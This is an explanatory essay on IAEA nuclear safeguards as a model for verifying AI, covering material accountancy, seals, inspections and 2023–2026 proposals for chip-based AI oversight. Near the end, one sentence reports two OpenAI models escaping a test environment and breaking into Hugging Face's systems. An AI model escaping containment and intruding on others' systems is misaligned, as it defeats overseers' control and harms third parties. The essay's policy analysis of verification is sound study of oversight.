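# IAEA nuclear safeguards as a template for international AI verification requirements

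## What IAEA safeguards check, and what an AI equivalent would check

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, has two jobs that are somewhat in tension: promoting the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checking that states do not use it to make weapons. Safeguards are the legal, technical and administrative measures the agency uses to verify that states keep their commitments on the peaceful use of nuclear material. Inspectors measure uranium and plutonium, compare the results with operators' records, install seals and cameras, and look for material that a state has not declared. Madden (2026), writing in *Viewpoint* as one of the agency's safeguards evaluators, put the number of states under safeguards at 192.

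As AI systems have grown more capable, many people have proposed an international body to check them, often calling it "an IAEA for AI". One version would let states deploy only AI models that an authorised body has certified as safe, based on a mathematical proof or a structured safety argument. The comparison with the IAEA makes the nuclear inspectors' task sound broader than it is. Safeguards inspectors check where certain materials are and what states do with them, while others are responsible for judging whether a reactor is safe to run.

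### The bargain and the agreements under it

Most safeguards rest on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that qualify are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states get them. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and to accept IAEA safeguards as a check on that promise. In exchange, they keep the right to civilian nuclear energy and a claim to share in the related trade and know-how, and every member, including the five, promises to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

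A trade rule backs up the treaty promise to accept inspections. Members may not supply nuclear material, or equipment made specially for processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material there comes under safeguards. A government that wants to buy a reactor or fuel abroad therefore also has a practical reason to let inspectors in.

The treaty leaves the procedures to separate agreements between the IAEA and each state. The usual one is the comprehensive safeguards agreement, which follows a model text called INFCIRC/153 that the agency's Board of Governors approved in 1971. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), it covers "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" of the state. Source material is mainly natural uranium and thorium. Special fissionable material is plutonium and enriched uranium, which are used in bombs and most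 reactor fuel. However, the full accounting procedures start only when uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich, so they do not apply to mines and ore mills. A state may also take material out of safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as submarine reactors, if it first makes an arrangement with the agency. States with very little nuclear material can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the procedures.

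Item-specific agreements are older and cover much less. Under the model text INFCIRC/66, from 1965, the agency checks only the items named in the agreement, such as a particular reactor, a consignment of fuel or a stock of heavy water. The state promises not to use those items for any military purpose, but the agreement does not restrict its use of anything else. India, Israel and Pakistan, which are not NPT members, have such agreements.

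The five nuclear-weapon states need not accept safeguards, but each has signed a voluntary offer agreement. The state lists civilian facilities, and the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect. The IAEA says these agreements were made partly because other countries worried that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage against uninspected competitors. The inspections aim only to show whether material has left a selected facility in a way the agreement does not allow, and they do not cover the weapons programmes.

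The United States and China, home to most of the leading AI developers, both accept IAEA safeguards voluntarily, because the NPT requires them only of states without nuclear weapons. A regime that applied the same division to AI would put its lightest duties on the countries with the most advanced models.

### One cycle, from declaration to conclusion

Suppose a non-nuclear-weapon state has a comprehensive agreement, a power reactor and a plant that makes fuel. The state must first send the IAEA an initial report on all the nuclear material that the agreement covers, within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The agency uses this report to open an inventory for the country and updates the inventory from further reports, which the state must send within 30 days of the end of any month in which stocks changed. After each physical stocktaking, the state also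 reports a material balance, which includes material unaccounted for (MUF), the difference between the stock recorded in the books and the stock physically measured.

The IAEA makes the safeguards agreement with the government, although a power company or fuel manufacturer usually takes the measurements and keeps the records. A national authority collects these operators' figures and sends them to the IAEA. An AI agreement would presumably need the same three layers, with AI companies as the operators.

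Inspectors also check design information, which describes each facility and how material moves through it. States once had to supply this only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, when most of the building work was over. In 1992 the Board approved a change, and states must now start supplying it as soon as they decide to build. Inspectors visit to compare the building with the drawings. Early notice also lets engineers leave room for the agency's equipment from the start, which costs less than retrofitting a finished plant. Madden describes this approach as "safeguards by design".

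Once the plant is running, inspectors routinely check the state's reports against the operator's records, and the records against the location, identity, quantity and composition of the material itself. The IAEA has several ways to stop an operator from preparing for these inspections. To prevent borrowing, in which two plants pass the same material back and forth so that inspectors count it twice, teams can arrive at both plants at the same time. At fuel fabrication plants, the operator files data on receipts, work in progress and shipments in a secure electronic mailbox, often daily, and inspectors arrive at random and at short notice. The operator has to commit to its figures without knowing when the next inspection will be, so any false entry risks being discovered.

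Inspectors cannot stay at a site permanently, so they leave devices behind. A seal closes a container or door so that nobody can open it without leaving a trace. Simpler seals have a unique number and unique surface markings and can be used only once. Electronic seals send a signal through a loop, often of optical fibre, and log each opening and closing. Cameras record movements that seals cannot detect, and other instruments measure radiation unattended and, where the state agrees, transmit the readings to Vienna. These devices maintain what the agency calls continuity of knowledge. If the seal is intact and the camera recorded nothing odd, inspectors can rely on last year's measurement instead of repeating it. If the seal is broken, they measure the material again, because a broken seal alone does not prove wrongdoing. According to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on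 innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), the agency maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras in 2025 and verified more than 24,000 seals.

Inspectors use environmental sampling to find traces left by the handling of nuclear material. They usually collect samples from equipment and building surfaces, but may also take water, soil or vegetation. Laboratories then test the samples for tiny amounts of uranium or plutonium, using mass spectrometry and techniques that analyse single particles. The isotopes in a particle can show what people did in a room, including activities that ended some time ago. If a plant has declared only low-enriched uranium and the samples contain highly enriched particles, the state has to explain the discrepancy. Because sampling doesn't rely on the state's records, it is useful for detecting activities that were never recorded.

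All of this information goes to analysts in Vienna, who evaluate the state as a whole. They use the state's own declarations, the results of the agency's field work, and other information, including scientific papers, trade statistics, satellite images, news, and material that other governments volunteer. The IAEA says the first two sources supply the great majority of what it uses. The third is not trivial, though. Xinhua reports that the agency bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025.

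The analysts also identify technically plausible ways the state could acquire material for a weapon, and the agency plans its inspections around them. In planning, the agency considers six factors, including the type of agreement in force, the state's nuclear industry, the quality of its national accounting system and its record of cooperation. Two countries with similar reactors can therefore receive rather different amounts of inspection. Each year the agency draws a conclusion for each state and reports it to the Board in the Safeguards Implementation Report.

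### How far inspectors may go

Inspectors' rights of access depend on the type of inspection, and are quite narrow for the basic types. Ad hoc inspections check the state's initial report, follow changes since then, and identify material that is about to leave the country or has just arrived. To check the initial report, inspectors may go anywhere that the report or their own inspections indicate there is nuclear material. Once the detailed arrangements for a facility are in place, routine inspections take over, and inspectors may see only the records and agreed "strategic points" in the plant. They give at least 24 hours' notice where the facility handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice elsewhere, although the agency may make some routine inspections with no notice. A reactor or a sealed store gets at most 50 person-days of routine inspection a year, and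 the smallest holdings get at most one inspection a year. The state must accept each inspector by name before the agency can send them.

The IAEA may ask for a special inspection if it considers that the state's information and the routine inspections together do not let it do its job. This can mean extra inspections or access to other places. The IAEA must first consult the state, and access beyond the usual points needs the state's agreement, though the Board can call for action it judges essential and urgent. A state with something to hide can refuse despite this strong formal power, as North Korea did in 1993.

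Iraq showed that inspections of declared nuclear material can miss a secret programme. It was a non-nuclear-weapon member of the NPT with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors had regularly checked its declared research-reactor fuel and reported no diversion. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council uncovered a large secret uranium enrichment programme. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, the same site as the declared fuel, in buildings that routine inspections did not reach.

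The IAEA had checked whether Iraq's declaration was correct, and it mostly was. But the agency had very few tools for finding undeclared material, so it could hardly check whether the declaration was complete. This gap was more practical than legal, because a comprehensive safeguards agreement gives the agency a duty to cover all nuclear material in peaceful activities, whether or not the state has declared it.

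In 1993 the IAEA began a planned two-year reform called Programme 93+2. The agency could adopt some of the measures under existing agreements. The rest needed new consent from states, so in May 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540. A state that brings a protocol into force must declare much more than nuclear material, including fuel-cycle research, a description of the buildings on each nuclear site, uranium mines, the manufacture of certain nuclear-related goods and exports of specified equipment. The first declaration is due within 180 days, and updates are due by 15 May each year. The reasoning is that a secret enrichment plant needs centrifuges, buildings and trained people long before it has a kilogram of enriched uranium, and that these are easier to notice.

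The protocol also adds the highest level of access, called complementary access. Inspectors may go anywhere on a declared nuclear site to check for anything undeclared, and to other locations to resolve a question or an inconsistency in what the state has told them. They must give 24 hours' written notice with reasons, or two hours' notice (less in exceptional circumstances) if they are already on the site for an inspection or a design visit. The agency may not use complementary access to check declarations "mechanistically or systematically". The state can ask for arrangements that protect commercial or weapons-related secrets, and if it cannot provide access to some locations, it may try to satisfy the agency by other means. Accounts of the protocol as a right to go anywhere at any time therefore overstate it. An Additional Protocol is also voluntary, and many states have only the comprehensive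 agreement, although the European Union called the two together "the current verification standard under the NPT" in a June 2026 statement to the Board.

### What the agency is willing to conclude

With both instruments in force, the IAEA can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. It first did so in 1999. The conclusion is worded as a positive finding, but it is based on analysts finding no indication that the state diverted declared material, carried out undeclared production at declared facilities, or had undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. It is therefore only about as reliable as the search behind it, which is why the agency will not draw it without the wider information and access that the protocol provides.

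The results for 2024, which Nuclear Engineering International set out by type of agreement, show how unevenly the assurance falls.

| States in 2024 | Number | What the IAEA concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, search for undeclared activities still under way | 61 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
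| Comprehensive agreement without Additional Protocol | 31 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Item-specific agreement (India, Israel, Pakistan) | 3 | The items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |
| Voluntary offer agreement (the five nuclear-weapon states) | 5 | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities or left safeguards as the agreement allows |
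| Small quantities protocol in its original 1974 form | 15 | No conclusion |

The strongest conclusion covers 75 of 190 states, about 40 per cent. The 15 states in the last row are believed to have little or no nuclear material, but the agency cannot confirm this because the original protocol excuses them from sending an initial report and admitting inspectors. The agency has decided that it can no longer draw a conclusion about a state on that basis. Three further NPT members had no comprehensive agreement in force, and the agency could draw no conclusion about them either.

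Rasheed (2026) reports in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* that the United Arab Emirates received the broader conclusion for 2025, its fourth in a row. This conclusion lets the agency apply "integrated safeguards" there. In such states, inspectors can do less at some declared facilities because they are more confident that no secret plant exists to process any nuclear material that might go missing.

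The IAEA says it cannot "provide absolute assurance" that states are keeping their obligations, but it seeks to give "credible assurances". It also aims to deter violations, since a government that expects early detection may decide not to try. Nobody can measure how much safeguards deter, as the agency acknowledges. Safeguards can serve neither purpose where inspectors cannot work. In June 2026, a confidential IAEA report on Iran described the agency as "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities", according to Ynetnews' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026).

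IAEA safeguards cover most of the world's countries with a modest number of inspections. The IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force in June 2025, and Xinhua reports nearly 3,000 field verifications that year. The latest count of sites, for 2024, is a little over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, so inspectors visit the average site two or three times a year. Inspectors spent just over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The IAEA can draw conclusions about whole countries from so little time on site because it also uses seals, cameras and accounting records, and because nuclear material stays where people put it and can be weighed.

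### The AI terms, and three different things to inspect

The AI model behind a modern chatbot is a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model or alter it. Developers produce the weights in a training run, in which specialised chips process large amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjust the numbers until the model does well at its task. A large run uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. Developers then usually train the model further to shape its behaviour, which takes far less work, and anyone else who has the weights can do the same.

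Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. It is measured in operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) or in chips multiplied by time, and either measure can be converted into the other. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) if they never idled. Real chips do idle, so the true figure would be lower, and an inspector who knew only the number of chips and the dates could calculate no more than an upper limit. Attestation, which is cryptographically signed evidence from the hardware about what software or model it is running, could narrow the gap between that limit and the true figure. It somewhat resembles an electronic seal that reports its own state.

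A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, as modelled, satisfies a written specification. The proof covers only the mathematical description of the system and the requirement that somebody wrote down. An assurance case, or safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence such as test results, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It can cover requirements that nobody knows how to state mathematically, but it relies on judgement. A certificate is a statement by an authorised body that a particular AI system has met a requirement, whether shown by formal verification or an assurance case.

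Arms controllers and computer scientists use "verification" to mean different things. Treaty verification means checking whether a state or company complies with an agreement, which IAEA inspectors do without formal proofs. In computer science, verification can mean formally proving that a model has some property, but such a proof can't show whether a government is running a different model somewhere else.

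An AI inspectorate could check several things that proposals often conflate, including hardware and training activity. For hardware, inspectors would check how many advanced chips a country has, where they are, and who controls them. This is the closest equivalent to nuclear accounting, because chips are physical objects that factories make, companies sell and data centres house. For training activity, they would check whether a developer has carried out a run that an agreement forbids, or one larger than it declared. The nuclear equivalent is the misuse of a declared facility, such as when an operator puts undeclared uranium into a safeguarded reactor to make plutonium. A run may break the rules even if every chip is accounted for, so inspectors would need logs, attestation or other evidence of what the chips were doing.

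An AI equivalent could instead check whether a model is safe, which is the purpose of a certificate. Safeguards have no counterpart to this. The IAEA publishes safety standards for reactors, but national regulators license the reactors, and a safeguards conclusion does not cover whether a plant might melt down. A rule that states may deploy only certified models is closer to reactor licensing, or to the approval of a new aircraft type, than to anything IAEA inspectors do under INFCIRC/153. The safeguards record is therefore little help in predicting whether an authority could judge a model's safety, though it is more useful for predicting whether anyone could tell if a state were running models it had never submitted.

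Iraq's lesson applies to all three. A state could accurately declare most of its data centres but leave one out. It could declare a data centre but not one of the runs inside it. Or it could have a model certified and then deploy a copy with altered weights.

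## How nuclear material is counted

Material accountancy is stocktaking for uranium and plutonium. It works well where measurement errors are small compared with the amount of material in a bomb. At the largest plutonium plants, the errors are many times larger than that amount, so the IAEA cannot rely on accountancy alone.

### Drawing up the balance

Accounting starts by dividing a site into material balance areas, each of which can be a whole reactor, one building, or part of a plant. The IAEA requires that someone be able to determine how much material is in every transfer into or out of an area, and how much is inside when a stocktaking is due. If a state asks, the IAEA can draw a special area around a process step that involves commercial secrets and account for the material by what enters and leaves.

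Each area has key measurement points, where the material is in a measurable form. These are usually the entrances, the exits (including the one for waste) and the stores. Operators record the material in batches, by weight. For plutonium they record grams of plutonium, and for enriched uranium they record both the total uranium and the uranium-235 in it, the isotope that matters for bombs.

These records give the book inventory, which is the stock that ought to be there. The operator then takes a physical inventory by measuring or estimating every batch actually present, usually once a year. At a plant that handles powders or liquids, this means stopping work and clearing out the equipment. Inspectors verify the result at the same time or soon afterwards. Subtracting the physical inventory from the book inventory gives the material unaccounted for (MUF):

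MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 2,000 kg and ships 1,900 kg. The book inventory is 600 kg. If the operator finds 597 kg, material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg. If the operator finds 602 kg, MUF is minus 2 kg. Fuel plants do not produce plutonium, so this apparent gain shows that MUF includes measurement error as well as any real loss.

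### Items and bulk material

Fuel arrives at a power reactor in sealed assemblies and is still in them when it leaves years later, so accountancy there is mostly a matter of counting assemblies. Material unaccounted for (MUF) should be exactly zero, and any other figure means that someone has made a mistake or an assembly is missing. Safeguards began with facilities like this. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) explains that as long as early inspectors could confirm that the fuel was still at the reactor, they could conclude that nobody had diverted the material in it.

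A count can still be wrong if some of the items are fakes, such as dummy fuel assemblies. Inspectors therefore measure a random sample. The IAEA's formula for the size of the sample is

n = N × (1 − β<sup>1/D</sup>)

where N is the number of items, β is the chance of missing the diversion that the agency is prepared to accept, and D is the smallest number of items a diverter would have to empty to get enough for a bomb. Take a store of 200 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A diverter who wants 8 kg must empty at least four cans. To have a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of the empty cans, inspectors have to check 88 of them. For a 50 per cent chance they need 32, and for a 20 per cent chance only 11. The agency uses all three levels, depending on how much assurance it wants. The formula assumes that an inspector who picks an empty can will notice. A diverter could instead take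 a little from many cans, so inspectors also weigh and analyse some of them more precisely.

Accounting is much harder when nuclear material is in bulk form rather than in discrete items. Reprocessing plants chop up spent fuel and dissolve it in acid to extract the plutonium. Other plants handle uranium as a gas or press plutonium powder into pellets. Some material sticks to pipes, some leaves in the waste, and every measurement has a small error. The agency therefore expects a nonzero figure for material unaccounted for (MUF) at these plants, and checks whether it is larger than measurement error can explain.

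The IAEA publishes the error it expects when a competent operator closes a material balance, expressed as a standard deviation relative to the amount of material. It is 0.2 per cent for uranium enrichment, 0.5 per cent for making plutonium fuel, 1 per cent for plutonium reprocessing, and 25 per cent for a separate waste store. These values date from the 1970s and still appear in the IAEA's 2022 glossary. Taking more measurements helps with random errors, which tend to cancel out, but not with the error from a badly calibrated instrument, which is in the same direction every time.

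### How much must be detected, and how soon

The IAEA bases its detection targets on the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb. The figure allows for losses during manufacture, so it differs from a critical mass. It is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more), and 75 kg of uranium-235 for low-enriched uranium. Almost 1.9 tonnes of typical reactor fuel, at 4 per cent enrichment, contains 75 kg of uranium-235.

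The conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb, determines how quickly inspectors must notice a loss. The estimate assumes the state has already built and tested everything else, and excludes transport and final assembly. The table lists the agency's conversion times alongside the detection goals in the 2001 IAEA glossary.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
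|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap | 8 kg or 25 kg | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, inside irradiated fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Inspectors use the two numbers together to decide what to look for and how often. They need to check a store of plutonium oxide roughly every month, closely enough to detect the loss of 8 kg, but a store of fresh low-enriched fuel only about once a year. A state that stole plutonium metal, however, could finish making weapon parts about three weeks before the one-month goal ran out. The agency may allow itself more time to detect a loss in states that have received the broader conclusion.

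Inspectors use different methods to detect abrupt and protracted diversion. In an abrupt diversion, someone removes a significant quantity at once. Inspectors look for this by visiting between the annual stocktakings. In a protracted diversion, someone takes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over the accounting period. Taking 8 kg over a year requires only about 150 g a week, which a single visit is unlikely to reveal, so inspectors look for protracted diversion in the annual balance.

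### An illustrative year at a large plant

At full capacity, the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in northern Japan would handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. If its material balance has an error of 1 per cent, the standard error of material unaccounted for (MUF) is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. These figures come from Johnson (2009), *The Safeguards at Reprocessing Plants under a Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty*. Johnson led the IAEA's safeguards project at the plant. Japan has repeatedly postponed the plant's completion, according to nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026).

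Even if nobody takes anything, MUF varies around zero from year to year. Inspectors must decide how large a MUF should trigger an alarm. If they accept a false alarm in 5 per cent of years when nothing is taken, and the errors follow a normal distribution, the threshold is 1.645 standard errors, or about 132 kg.

A real loss of 132 kg, equal to the alarm threshold, would set off the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to make the loss look smaller as larger. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, the loss must exceed the threshold by another 1.645 standard errors, for a total of 3.29 standard errors, or about 263 kg. That is enough material for about 33 bombs.

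| Plutonium taken in the year | Chance that the annual balance raises an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 8 kg (one significant quantity) | 6% |
| 80 kg | 26% |
| 132 kg | 50% |
| 263 kg | 95% |

The annual balance is therefore almost useless for detecting the theft of one bomb's worth of material, because an alarm is barely more likely than in a year with no theft. It is more useful against larger thefts, since a government that took ten bombs' worth in a year would run a one-in-four risk of an alarm even if every other safeguard failed.

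Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, reports that Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did this calculation for Rokkasho in 1990 and got 246 kg, evidently from a slightly lower throughput. By then the IAEA had acknowledged that it could not meet the goal of 8 kg at such plants, and for a time it used a looser target based on what instruments could detect. It later dropped that target, and Lyman suggests that doing so may have served to hide how weak the method was.

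Lyman also argues that inspectors should accept more false alarms, as airport security does, to catch more thefts. That could help at a small plant, but here the errors are too large. To have a 95 per cent chance of detecting an 8 kg loss, inspectors would have to set the threshold so low that they would raise an alarm in 94 of every 100 years in which no material was taken. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, also warn that operators who get too many alarms may ignore them or even switch the system off.

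Better instruments would solve the problem only if they reduced the measurement error at Rokkasho to about 0.03 per cent, the level needed to detect a loss of 8 kg reliably in the plant's annual balance. Johnson considered an error of 0.7 to 0.8 per cent, and even at 0.7 per cent the smallest detectable loss would still be 184 kg.

More frequent balances are more promising. The plant would handle about 154 kg in a week, and 3.29 times 1 per cent of that is only 5 kg, so a weekly balance could in principle reveal the abrupt loss of a significant quantity. But a full stocktaking at a large plant takes about a week. Near-real-time accountancy avoids the need for one by estimating how much material is inside the equipment while it runs. These estimates also have errors, and Kuperman and colleagues report a total uncertainty of 6 per cent for one such system at Rokkasho. Weekly balances are also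 less effective against gradual theft, because a loss of 150 g a week is far below the 5 kg that each balance could reveal.

### Plutonium stuck in the equipment

The Plutonium Fuel Production Facility at Tokai, Japan, had this problem. It mixed plutonium and uranium oxides to make reactor fuel. Workers handled the powder in gloveboxes, sealed cabinets with gloves built into the walls. Soon after the plant opened in 1988, its operator noticed that plutonium was sticking to the inside of the gloveboxes.

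The operator worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States to build a system that could measure this residue without taking the gloveboxes apart. Its measurements had an uncertainty of about 15 per cent. By 1994, MUF had grown to about 69 kg, so the uncertainty was more than 10 kg. Even if the missing plutonium was probably all in the gloveboxes, the IAEA could not rule out that somebody had taken enough for a bomb.

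The agency wanted the operator to cut open the gloveboxes and measure the plutonium directly. Lyman recounts that the operator resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, an advocacy group in Washington, made the discrepancy public in 1994. Japanese officials then confirmed that the plutonium had built up as dust in 17 gloveboxes, according to Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994). "We never expected so much plutonium would remain stuck in the production line," a spokesman for the operator said.

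The operator shut the plant, recovered the plutonium and replaced old gloveboxes, at a cost of $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that MUF was below 10 kg, though Kuperman and colleagues note that it was not below one significant quantity. The cause was innocent. The accounts had correctly shown that something was wrong, but not whether the missing plutonium had collected as dust or been stolen. Finding out took more than two years, even though the country was cooperating with the agency.

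### Why seals and cameras must back up the books

A diverter can exploit this uncertainty in two main ways. One is to take material and leave the records true, hoping that the loss will look like measurement error. The IAEA calls this diversion into MUF. The other is to falsify the accounts by recording that a container is full when it is not. This keeps MUF low, but an inspector who measures the container may discover the shortfall.

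Containment and surveillance can detect removals that accounting misses. Someone who takes 8 kg of plutonium from the illustrative plant has only a 6 per cent chance of setting off the accounting alarm, but still has to get it out of a tank and through a door. At reprocessing plants, inspectors put seals on tanks of plutonium solution and aim cameras at the spent-fuel pool and at the route to the cell where machines cut up the fuel. A broken seal can reveal the removal of a few kilograms even where the balance is uncertain by 80 kg.

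Kuperman and colleagues note that cameras and seals cannot cover all of a reprocessing plant because it has so many pipes, valves, pumps and tanks. They conclude that these devices are no substitute for better measurement. Johnson recommended adding random inspections at short notice.

Material accounting can reveal losses that other instruments miss, though often late. In 2005, accounting staff at the THORP reprocessing plant in north-west England found that the amounts entering and leaving did not match. A pipe had broken and was leaking dissolved fuel into a sealed concrete cell. Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* puts the leak at 83,000 litres, containing 160 kg of plutonium, or twenty significant quantities. Several of the plant's leak detectors were not working properly, so the accounts gave the first warning. The leak had been running for at least eight months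 before the company found it, against a detection goal of one month.

### The physical facts behind the method

Nuclear accountancy depends on how uranium and plutonium behave, so an AI inspectorate could use the method only for something that behaved similarly. The balance equation relies on the material being conserved. Chemical processing does not destroy plutonium, so any that is missing from one place must be in another. Radioactive decay and nuclear reactions change the amounts, but at known rates. Plutonium-241, for example, has a half-life of 14.35 years, so a store loses almost 5 per cent of that isotope each year, and the operator records the loss.

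Forgetting such corrections can create a large apparent loss. In January 2003, Japan disclosed that the Tokai reprocessing plant, which is separate from the fuel plant, had recovered 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than it should have received in spent fuel. A few months later the government reduced the gap to 59 kg, as The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reported. It attributed the other 147 kg to liquid waste (106 kg), the metal tubes that had held the fuel (12 kg), and decay into americium (29 kg). The IAEA said it remained confident that nobody had diverted any plutonium. Kuperman and colleagues doubt that Japan could know the figures so precisely, because plutonium in waste is hard to measure.

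Nobody can copy plutonium. If 8 kg turns up in a secret workshop, it either came from an existing stock or was made in a reactor. Theft therefore always leaves the original stock short, even if the shortfall is too small to measure.

Uranium and plutonium give off radiation, so inspectors can check a container without opening it. They can measure the escaping neutrons, or the heat that plutonium produces as it decays. For more precision, a laboratory dissolves a small sample and analyses it chemically. Radiation measurements work best on pure material. At Tokai, the uncertainty for heavily contaminated plutonium scrap was 10 to 50 per cent.

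Finally, bomb material is hard to make. Plutonium occurs naturally only in traces, so a state must irradiate uranium in a reactor, then separate the plutonium from intensely radioactive spent fuel. Natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and raising that to 20 per cent or more takes an enrichment plant. Kuperman and colleagues counted only about 25 plants worldwide that were enriching uranium, reprocessing fuel or making plutonium fuel. Inspectors can concentrate on so few plants, provided no state has secretly built another, as Iraq did.

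## The view that AI needs its own safeguards system, built on chips

Advanced AI chips share some of the properties that let inspectors account for plutonium. They are physical objects, few companies can make them, and a developer needs thousands of them to train a leading model. People who want a safeguards system for AI therefore propose tracking the chips, roughly as the IAEA tracks nuclear material, and checking what their owners use them for.

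*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, starts from a problem of trust. Governments and companies might all prefer slower and more careful development, but any that slows down alone may fall behind a rival. The report compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would both gain by cooperating but each has a reason to cheat. If each side can check on the other, they can make deals that neither would otherwise risk. The report's example is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles after negotiators had found new ways to verify missile limits.

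Chips are the obvious thing to check because the other main inputs to AI, data and algorithms, are information, which is easy to copy and hide. Harack and colleagues expect control over hardware to stay useful even if AI methods change, since every model needs hardware to run.

Supporters also argue that the many gaps critics expect in such a system could be narrowed over time, as states strengthened nuclear safeguards after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. Governments that waited for a crisis, they say, would have to start with no register of chips, no trained inspectors and no legal right of entry.

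### From 2023 to the calls of 2026

In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They wanted an international authority to oversee any project above a certain level of capability or compute. It would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and limit how they deployed their models. They thought tracking compute and energy use might make this workable, and that companies could start by following some of the rules voluntarily. The next month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one.

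Safety tests and limits on deployment go beyond what the IAEA does, so from early on "an IAEA for AI" has meant both an inspectorate and a licensing office.

Calls for AI verification in 2026 were more urgent than earlier ones and mostly vaguer about institutions. In June, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued that a real slowdown would need leading labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to verify that the others had stopped. It added that earlier verification regimes had taken decades to build, and "we don't have that long", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

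In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, staff at the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet or name an agency. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, built on the request by recommending that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes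 build up the technical capacity for them. This approach would create a network of governments with no central inspectorate.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei's precedent for the evaluators is banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the bank. This suits his purpose better than the IAEA would, because an embedded evaluator can watch how a company trains a model from day to day, while a visiting inspector who counts chips can't observe this.

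Altman and Amodei both spoke to the UN Security Council on 23 September. Altman asked for international standards, fast and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for sharing them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). This is much looser than the authority he proposed in 2023. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, went further and called for governments to license frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, a reply to Amodei, came closest to the 2023 proposals. It recommends a UN process on verification and a body, working with the UN, that could certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

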